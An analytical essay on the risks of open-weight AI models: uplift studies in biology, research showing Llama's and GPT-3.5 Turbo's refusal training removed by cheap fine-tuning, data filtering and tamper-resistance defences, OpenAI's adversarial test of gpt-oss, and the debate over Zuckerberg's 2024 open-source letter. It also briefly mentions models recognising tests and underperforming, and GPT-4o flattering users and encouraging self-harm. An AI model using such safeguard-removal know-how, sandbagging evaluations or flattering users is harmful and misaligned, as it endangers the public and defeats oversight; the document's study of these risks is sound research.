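In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The novices worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the true figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9. On three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts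 had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so if the novices took longer, the extra time may explain part of their lead.

The models often scored better alone than novices did when using them, which suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the developers' safeguards. That supports the critic's point about closed models, at least for the safeguards of mid-2025.

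In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without teachers or written instructions, on tasks representing the stages of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

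That result is weak support for Zuckerberg because, with so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Together, these results best fit a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

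Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Zuckerberg had also pointed to YouTube, but he claimed that it held the instructions, whereas these novices were trying to learn practical skills.

The two trials tested different skills, which makes their main results easier to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues tested what people could work out on a screen, while Hong and colleagues tested hands-on laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, AI helped most with routine procedures and often gave wrong details for a harder task. Slides on the California State Assembly's website suggest that models had not helped would-be attackers more because of the models' error rate and users' lack of skill at questioning them. Both limits are likely to weaken as models improve and people get more practice.

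### Whether Zuckerberg's answer still holds

Zuckerberg's answer was probably close to the truth for Llama 2. Nobody has shown that the model gave a novice meaningful help beyond the internet, and far better models gave only modest help in the laboratory two years later. But his argument that the information was online does not show that a model adds no risk. Zhang and colleagues' control group could use the whole internet and still did much worse than the people who also had AI. Zuckerberg repeated the comparison with search engines in 2024.

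Closed developers no longer rely on that answer for their best models. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, though Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its higher threshold, which concerns experts and new weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability. These judgements depend partly on caution, and the companies have an interest in appearing responsible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the evidence of biological help "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". It also warns that a model may recognise a test and perform below its ability, so a reassuring result could be misleading.

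The concern extends beyond novices. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that the scenario he feared most was an accidental release from a deliberate programme. The people running such a programme would already have training and equipment, so trials with undergraduates provide little evidence of how much AI would help them.

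Developers of open models cannot rely on refusals. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) records Meta's claim that the first Muse Spark, a closed model, refused 98 per cent of requests about biological weapons. A similar figure for Muse Spark Open would matter far less than what the model could do without refusals.

Some developers now try to measure the added risk before release, but they do not always compare their models with the internet. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This design did not measure how much more either model helped than a search engine would. The developers concluded that neither model offered novices material help, but they also reported that the study had few participants,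 one extreme result and no statistical significance, so it could not have ruled out a substantial effect.

Comparing each release with a rival's latest model can also hide a growing danger. If five successive models each make an attacker 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the fifth model makes success about 2.5 times as likely as it was before the first. Including an internet-only group in every trial, and blocking its access to AI as Hong and colleagues did, would show the total increase.

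## Experiments that removed Llama's refusals

Tristan Harris said his engineers had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2, and participants in the Gopal study put questions to a version that answered everything. In October 2023, researchers began publishing measurements of how little it cost to make such a version. Their results shifted attention from how well Meta's safety training worked to what the model could do once someone removed it.

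### Why refusals are fragile

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely reply to certain requests. The same weights hold the grammar, history and chemistry the model has learned. Anyone who has downloaded them can adjust them further, whether to improve the model's Welsh or to make refusals rarer, and nothing in the file prevents either change.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Refusal training can therefore stop a chatbot from explaining how a poison works, but the model generally keeps the knowledge, and more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

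Developers can add protection outside the weights with a second program that checks requests and answers, such as Llama Guard, which Meta publishes. In comments to a US government agency, Meta (2024) argued that such tools, combined with its models, "increase safety at the system level". That is true for a company that installs the filter in its product, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off.

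### How cheaply researchers removed them

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Another experiment, also costing under $200, left the 70-billion-parameter version refusing only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. In 2024 researchers undid Llama 3's safety training with one minute of computing for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that even harmless fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of Llama 2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than deliberate attacks did.

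These findings are strong evidence about refusals but provide little evidence about danger. A refusal rate of 1 per cent means the model tried to answer nearly every harmful request, but it does not show that the answers were correct or that a criminal could not have found them elsewhere. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the *BadLlama* researchers, had predicted a wave of spam after the first Llama leaked, and the experiments did not test that prediction either.

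The result about harmless fine-tuning matters most to honest customers. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model for a school app without realising that it has also weakened the safeguards. Later work suggests that this happens less predictably than they found. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, two of them Llamas, on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Safety generally got worse early in training and then recovered. By the end, only the smaller Llama gave more harmful answers on average than it had at the start, and one of the other models gave fewer.

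Some of the apparent harm came from how the researchers measured it. Models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer everything with a single letter, including questions about crime, and Meta's own Llama Guard, the program judging the answers, marked many of these letters as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that changing the test questions or the judge could change the conclusion. These findings concern accidental damage and give no reason to doubt that people can remove refusals deliberately.

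### The argument from cheap removal

Gade and colleagues concluded that safety training does not prevent misuse once a developer has published the weights. They expected later models to be able to do much more harm, and they wanted developers to consider this before deciding whether to release them.

The argument is that because people can remove refusals cheaply, a company that publishes a model with refusals has in practice also published it without them. On this view, the company should base its decision on what the model can do without refusals, and how politely the official version behaves is a matter of product quality.

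The evidence that Llama's refusals can be removed cheaply is about as strong as evidence in this field gets, since several groups did it on several models. It is less clear that Meta therefore "handed out the model without them", because most people who download Llama will never alter it. But one person can remove the refusals and post the altered model for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

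The remaining inconvenience prevents some types of harm better than others. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up when a chatbot refuses, and since such harm comes from large numbers of impulsive people, even a weak obstacle prevents some of it. Refusals do least to prevent the attacks that safety advocates fear most, such as biological attacks, because someone planning one would have to spend months on it and would hardly give up over $200 or the search for an altered copy.

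The argument does not show that Meta should have kept Llama 2 closed. A company that accepted it would test whether a model could do serious harm, and could release a model too weak to do so even without refusal training. Meta released the base versions of Llama 2 without such training. A safety advocate who accepts the argument and opposes a release therefore has to show that the particular model can do something seriously harmful.

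### What accelerationists and the makers of uncensored models say

The best-known defenders of open models have mostly not disputed that people can get versions without safeguards. According to accounts of the Senate forum, Zuckerberg did not deny that people could get an unguarded Llama 2, but he disputed that it offered anything not already on the internet. Luke Sernau had already called Google's control over its models a fiction, and George Hotz wanted a powerful AI of his own at home.

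The experiments confirmed what people with these views already believed. The dispute is then about how capable a given model is, which researchers can try to measure. But a test showing that an unguarded model was dangerous would not have changed Marc Andreessen's position, because he granted that criminals would use AI and still opposed limits on release.

Programmers who publish "uncensored" models, such as Eric Hartford, go further and regard removing refusals as an improvement. The search company Perplexity later provided a better example for their case than any complaint about jokes, by retraining DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions Perplexity's model among several public uncensored models. Few safety advocates would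 object to this retraining, which was possible only because DeepSeek had published the weights.

Safety researchers also need models that don't refuse requests. Gopal and colleagues used one in their study of biological weapons, and OpenAI keeps versions of its own models that refuse nothing so it can find out what information they can provide. Novelists writing about murder and security analysts taking apart computer viruses have good reason to want such models too.

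These benefits weigh heavily when the worst an altered model can do is offend its owner, but they do not settle what should happen when it harms someone else. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The owner's right to control his own computer is a poor justification for harming the children in those images. The evidence that text models cause harm is much thinner. Counting altered models does not add to it, because nobody knows what most of their users do with them.

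### Closed models with the same weakness

Work by Henderson and colleagues gave defenders of open release a good reply. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its service without seeing the weights, and the researchers used this to break the model's safeguards for less than 20 cents. They called it "just as easy and affordable" to do this to closed models as to open ones. They advised governments to pay more attention to how people use models than to whether the weights are public.

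The researchers also succeeded with training material that contained nothing explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag, so checking customers' material would not have been enough to prevent this. They listed other possible remedies, such as filtering the original training data, but judged none foolproof.

The reply shows that a company cannot call its model safe merely because it is closed. If customers can retrain the model, the company should also ask what the model would do without refusals. The argument that refusals can be removed cheaply therefore extends to some closed models, and the case for applying it to open ones is no weaker.

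After safeguards fail, the developer of a closed model still has options that the developer of an open model lacks. It can screen the altered model's answers, close the customer's account, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most capable models. Henderson and colleagues accept that closed models may be easier to protect in future, although the company might have to inspect all its customers' data. Casper and colleagues give an example of the difference between closed and open models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

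### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to make an unguarded model less dangerous by removing dangerous information from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats, and in one version a second program then checked the flagged documents more carefully. The stricter version discarded about 8 per cent of the documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

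The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 rounds of adjustments to their weights on 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back either.

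This was a better result than refusal training had ever achieved, because filtering changes what the unguarded model can do and leaves much less for an attacker to uncover. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 to rent, and an attacker with a large budget could do far more. The test also used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous ability. Scores on such questions can mislead, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-option set. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, but even a perfect score would not show that a model could help anyone in a laboratory.

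Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a model can use information it never learned if an attacker supplies it. The filtered models did well on the same kind of question when given a passage containing the answer. A second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made this attack harder. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

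O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would give limited help, since a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. That is plausible for a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial did much better with AI than with the internet alone. A model that knew no virology might also search badly, as a novice does, but Casper and colleagues write that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

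The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their check on ordinary knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with what the filter removes. Someone developing a vaccine might therefore find a filtered model less useful, and could not restore the missing knowledge as cheaply as Hartford could delete a refusal. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering suits every danger. It has worked best on whole fields of science and poorly on general tendencies such as toxic language. In computer security, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

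### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Other researchers have tried to train a finished model so that later changes cannot easily undo its safeguards. Some simulate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model, a method called unlearning.

Defences against hostile training have a poor record. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their defences survive training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers little reason to use them.

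People who design defences also tend to prepare a model for a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker can try others. *TamperBench* (2026) tried to make comparisons fairer by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and varying each attack's settings. The defences that developers had added after the main training largely failed.

Making a model withstand more fine-tuning steps may not achieve much. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to run thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. They accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them a nuisance. A defence that raised the price from $200 to $200,000 would stop most criminals but probably not a government. No defence published by 2026 had come close to demonstrating such an increase.

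A developer could also delay making the model's weights available for download, a step that can't be reversed. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, first through the company's own service and then more widely, while the developer watches for misuse and can still withdraw it. One variant keeps part of the model on the company's computers, but this makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another encrypts the model, which so far works only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a hundredth of the size of the smallest Llamas. Staging would reveal careless misuse and unexpected abilities, but a patient attacker would wait until the model could be downloaded.

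### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI came closest to applying the argument that refusals can be removed cheaply to its own release decision. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it attacked the larger of the two models itself. Wallace and colleagues at the company objected to the usual practice, for which they cited Meta's Llama 3 as an example, of reporting how often a new open model refuses unsafe requests. Such figures describe the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it.

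OpenAI imagined an attacker with good technical skills and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for a human expert.

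The table compares the altered model with o3, which was then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
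| Long answers on the stages of making a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The altered model still fell short of human experts on procedures that had gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that took part in the Gopal study, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 in these tests, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

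OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but did not significantly advance them, and it released the model.

The hacking results were more reassuring. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and in simulated computer networks neither it nor o3 completed any task without hints. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone privately searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be detected.

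OpenAI's test also produced discouraging evidence about data filtering. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection leaves many copies of the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. But it suggests that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little without details of what it removed and a test of the result.

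Wallace and colleagues list most of the worst-case test's limits. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, so a better-equipped attacker might get more from the model. However, they gave the rival open models no hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. OpenAI designed the test, marked most of it and made the release decision, although it took advice from outside groups.

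They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk add up over a series of releases. The comparison with o3 was soon outdated. OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues put open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that applies to biology, open models would have reached the level of ChatGPT Agent by about the middle of 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap refers to general ability.

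### What other developers tested

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. They worried that without such tests, developers could get good safety scores with superficial safeguards that users could remove after downloading the model.

Meta took a different approach in 2025 with Code World Model, a model for programmers. It compared the model with other open ones, found it less capable in dangerous areas and treated that as grounds for publishing the weights. It did not test hostile fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The comparison may well have been sufficient for a model that was weaker than its rivals, but the assumption is harder to defend, given what *BadLlama*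 had shown about Meta's own models two years earlier. A malicious user without that expertise could use an altered copy that an expert had posted.

In October 2026 Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, but the announcement did not mention any attempt to remove those safeguards through further training.

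## Zuckerberg's 2024 case for open-source AI and the replies

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg published an open letter with it, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He had told the Senate forum ten months earlier that Meta's people were not zealots about openness, but he now argued that releasing weights was better for programmers, for Meta and for the world, and safer than keeping them secret.

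Elon Musk, the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and many venture capitalists praised the letter, TIME reported. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended it as a summary of the major arguments for open AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI as thezvi, thought it left out most of the serious objections and answered it point by point in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*

The stakes were higher than with Llama 2, which had been far behind GPT-4. Meta claimed that Llama 3.1 was the first open model to reach the frontier. Mowshowitz and the Understanding AI article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* placed it a little below the leading closed models but ahead of every earlier open one. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, noted that Meta had also changed the licence to let developers use the model's output to train other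 models.

### The comparison with Linux

Zuckerberg began with the history of operating systems. Large technology companies once wrote their own closed versions of Unix, and few people thought such advanced software could be developed any other way. Linux first became popular because it was free and programmers could change it. Later it also became more secure and more advanced than its closed rivals. He expected AI to develop similarly.

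The comparison with Linux fails because people can't inspect Llama the way they can inspect source code. A programmer can read Linux's code line by line until she finds the faulty instruction and corrects it. If Llama 3.1 gives bad medical advice, she can't find the fault by reading through the model's 405 billion numbers. She can fine-tune the model to behave better, but without Meta's training data she can't find what caused the fault.

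Linux also improved because thousands of outsiders contributed changes to a shared program. But volunteers could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning it. Meta had to train new models, which took 39.3 million hours of chip time. A company that adopted Llama to avoid depending on OpenAI would therefore depend on Meta for the next version.

These objections defeat the historical analogy but leave most of the practical benefits intact. A business that has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using it whatever Meta does next, and can keep its data private. Ball added that cloud companies would compete to run the model cheaply, whereas OpenAI alone sets the price of its models. Zuckerberg's claim that running the model oneself costs about half as much as using GPT-4o needs more qualification. Alyssa Vance, a critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, replied that this held only for a firm with millions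 of dollars of hardware, its own engineers and constant demand.

### Meta's business reasons

Zuckerberg was open about what Meta stood to gain. Apple controls which apps iPhone owners can install, takes a share of app revenue and has blocked features that Meta wanted to offer. He did not want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI products. If Llama became the standard, other people would build tools for it and Meta could use them. He cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its data centre designs and saved billions of dollars once suppliers adopted them.

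Ball called this "commoditizing your complements". A company benefits when the things its customers use alongside its product become cheap, and Meta sells advertising, not access to models. Sceptics quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (Pigman, 2024) said Meta was late to the AI boom and wanted to spoil the market for the companies ahead of it.

Zuckerberg suggested that closed laboratories warned about open models because they made their money by selling access. Everyone in this exchange had a financial motive, so we can't tell who was right from motives alone, but they do help to predict behaviour. A company that publishes weights because it costs little may stop when the cost rises, and Zuckerberg's business case did not commit Meta to openness after that point.

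Mowshowitz saw a contradiction in Zuckerberg's business case. Zuckerberg said that Meta would lose little by giving Llama away because rivals would soon have something as good, but also that Meta had to build it to avoid relying on a rival. Both claims can be true if the competition exists partly because Meta publishes its models. But then Meta is paying to create that competition, and would have to keep paying with each new generation of models.

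### Accidental harm and outside scrutiny

Zuckerberg divided safety risks into unintentional and intentional harm. He expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because anyone could examine them, and argued that open software had historically been more secure for the same reason. He counted as unintentional harm both AI's influence on billions of users and "the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity". He wrote little more than that phrase about catastrophic risk, though Mowshowitz slightly overstated the omission when he wrote that the letter did not mention the subject at all.

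The Mozilla signatories had made the same argument the year before, and it holds for everyday faults that users want corrected. Mowshowitz replied that the argument depends on users wanting safety. Linux users want their systems to be secure because a flaw mostly hurts them, but the owner of an AI system may be willing to accept a risk that falls on other people.

He also thought that Zuckerberg's two categories were incomplete. If every firm in an industry lets AI agents make more of its decisions because its competitors do, people may end up with less control than any of them wanted. This could happen without any firm intending harm or making a mistake that a programmer could report and fix, and scrutiny of the weights would not prevent it.

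The argument from scrutiny also has a timing problem when applied to loss of control. Outside researchers get an open model at the same time as everyone else, so they may find a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, but not before release. If Meta gave them access on its own machines before release, it could act on what they found. The argument is therefore sound for faults that people can fix later, but weak for the catastrophes Zuckerberg also tried to apply it to.

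### Deliberate harm and the larger defender

Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had models of about the same generation, governments and large companies could use their far greater computing power to stop criminals who had less. His example was Meta, which runs AI systems on a very large scale to protect its social networks.

Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that a defender has to get lucky every time and an attacker only once. A virus can kill within days, he said, but a treatment can take years to reach people. His argument holds for biological weapons, because extra computing power does little to shorten a clinical trial or get doses to people. It is less convincing for software, which a large company can search for flaws and repair quickly.

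Even there, the larger actor has to be the one under attack. A criminal with a good model probably won't attack Meta, but he might attack a small hospital that has one overworked technician and hasn't installed last year's updates. Microsoft's computing power protects that hospital only if Microsoft finds the flaw first and the hospital installs the fix.

Mowshowitz questioned Zuckerberg's example of Meta's own networks. Meta can keep spammers in check partly because its tools are better than theirs, so he could not see why giving them the same tools would help. Zuckerberg would have to answer that an advantage in computing power is enough on its own, but he did not show this, and it will not be equally true of spam, hacking and disease.

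Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian governments would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. Llama might help a poorer dictatorship more than it helps China, which can train its own models. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that cyberattacks and disinformation threaten countries with young institutions and little money more than they threaten the United States. Zuckerberg had no answer to this, since his whole defence relies on institutions with plenty of computers.

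### Secrecy and Chinese espionage

Zuckerberg then addressed the objection that open release hands American technology to China. He replied that closing the models "will not work" and would harm only America and its allies. He argued that Chinese spies are skilled, that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop them, and that model weights are easy to copy. He thought that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best AI, while universities and start-ups would not.

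Miotti replied that Zuckerberg "admits that advanced AI technology is easily stolen by hostile actors" and proposes to give it to them for free. Mowshowitz agreed that the laboratories had poor security and concluded that they should improve it. He added that anyone who really believed secrets were impossible to keep should want to prevent dangerous models from being built, because they would certainly leak.

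Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who thought the release of Llama 3.1 was beneficial, replied that a government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret, so theft gives only one more party access. Publication gives everyone access, including criminals who could not have stolen the model themselves. Heim also thought weights were easier to guard than code or research ideas because the files are so large. At two bytes per weight, the 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that held it to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it, and someone might notice during that time.

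This reply succeeds because Zuckerberg showed that the companies' security was bad, but not that it had to stay bad, and he treated one foreign government getting a model as equivalent to the whole world getting it. He also compared a world with open models to one without them, which few of his critics wanted. Mowshowitz didn't object to publishing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but he wanted a limit on how capable an open model could be.

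Zuckerberg's argument was stronger for Llama 3.1 itself. Arthur Breitman, another critic of his defeatism, had no doubt that China could build a similar model by itself. If so, keeping Llama 3.1 closed would have denied China little more than a saving of time and money. Chinese military researchers' use of earlier Llama models is a separate matter.

### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

Meta published more evidence about misuse with this release than it had with Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on the cyberattack tests. The table shows the four tests most relevant to the dispute.

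| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with the model's help | 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a practice break-in without a model and an hour on a similar one with the 405-billion version | Novices completed 22% more stages with the model and experts 6% fewer; neither difference was statistically significant |
| Hacking by the model alone | The model issued commands against a Windows server with known flaws, in 85 runs | It found ways the server might be reached, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed |
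| Targeted phishing | The model tried to deceive 250 victims, all simulated by another model | On a sample, human judges scored it 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Planning a chemical or biological attack | Pairs of people had six hours to write a plan, some with the internet only and some with Llama as well; specialists scored the plans | No significant difference |

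Meta called the benefit to hackers negligible, but the first test can't establish that. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people's results varied so much that the study could detect only a large effect, so the novices' 22 per cent advantage might be real or due to chance. Everyone also used the model in the second session, after an hour of practice, which would tend to make it look more useful. But by then some volunteers were running late for meetings, and some let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete ones. One participant found the AI "as bad as I am" at such puzzles, and no novice finished all the stages in either session.

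Oddly, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded in 24 per cent of phishing attempts and the much larger version in only 14 per cent. The 70-billion version also simulated the victim and scored the outcome, and Mowshowitz wondered whether this biased the results in its favour. Wan and colleagues checked the automatic persuasion scores against four human judges and found close agreement, but on only ten cases. Real people may also respond quite differently from a language model given the role of an accountant.

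Unlike the study by Gopal and colleagues the year before, the weapons study had a comparison group. The participants with Llama could also use web search, a library of hundreds of scientific papers and tools for running calculations. Some pairs had no training, while others had some scientific or operational experience. The specialists scored each plan on obtaining the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a preliminary study established how many participants were needed, but it gives neither their number nor their scores, so outsiders can't tell how large a benefit the study might have missed. The study also ended with a written plan and tested no laboratory work.

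Mowshowitz objected that Meta had to test the version attackers would have, which was Llama 3.1 with its refusals removed, retrained for the purpose and connected to other software. Jeffrey Ladish wrote on Twitter that his group could already remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version for 50 cents. Meta had partly met Mowshowitz's demand by using a version with no refusal training in the phishing test and giving volunteers in the weapons study additional tools. But the descriptions of the hacking and weapons studies leave out whether the volunteers' copies could refuse requests. Wan and colleagues also concede that a skilled attacker might get further by retraining the model or building better software around it.

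Mowshowitz nevertheless judged the model "99%+ to be safe enough", because people had used GPT-4 and similar models for more than a year without disaster. He said that Meta's tests would probably have missed a danger if there had been one. His assessment of Meta's evidence is about right. The evidence makes it unlikely that the model would greatly help attackers, but it would not be enough to justify releasing a model that people had other reasons to fear. Ball was more generous to Meta and thought it had described its tests for catastrophic risks in more detail than other leading laboratories had.

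Most attacks Ladish knew of had used GPT-4, because it was better than any open model. He thought Llama 3.1 was close enough in quality that some criminals might now prefer it, since it would not refuse requests once they had altered it and Meta could not close their accounts. Andrew Critch, the safety researcher who had criticised e/acc's indifference to extinction, welcomed the release but warned that the day was approaching when publishing a frontier model would be irresponsible.

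### Ball's explanation of the disagreement

In Hyperdimensional, Ball traced the dispute to different expectations about the future of AI. Zuckerberg imagined AI as a new layer of computing in countless products, some using open models and some closed ones. Many safety advocates, in Ball's view, imagined a single, almost godlike superintelligence that would take over much of the world's productive work. People who expect the first future will want as many people as possible to have the technology, while those who expect the second will be appalled at the idea of posting it on a website.

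This explains Zuckerberg's ease with the Linux comparison, which makes sense only if AI remains a tool, and Mowshowitz's complaint that a reader of the letter would hardly know it was about AI. But a person can share Zuckerberg's view of AI completely and still worry that one of those countless products will help somebody make a virus. Chaudhry's objections do not involve superintelligence either.

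Ball also criticized safety advocates for their past proposals. The Center for AI Safety had proposed what he called a de facto ban on open models weaker than Llama 3.1, and the company Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the State Department, had recommended making it a felony to release such a model. He thought those proposals now looked "a bit silly", since hardly anyone believed that Llama 3.1 had made the world more dangerous. One reader replied that most safety advocates he followed had never considered models of this class catastrophic, and that people who predict a superintelligence takeover are generally trying to prevent one.

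An organisation that wanted to ban something harmless has given others reason to distrust the next threshold it proposes. But people who set the danger threshold too low in 2024 could still be right that one exists. Ball accepted this when he wrote that the advocates might look less silly after the next generation of models.

### The fight over SB 1047

When Zuckerberg published the letter, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that could have limited what Meta released next. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had written it with the support of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1. The July version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train.

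Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1, which was below that limit. A common estimate, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of text, gives a similar figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ for 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The next Llama might well have exceeded the limit.

The developer of a covered model would have had to protect it from theft during training, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or, for some kinds of attack, at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules for fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training.

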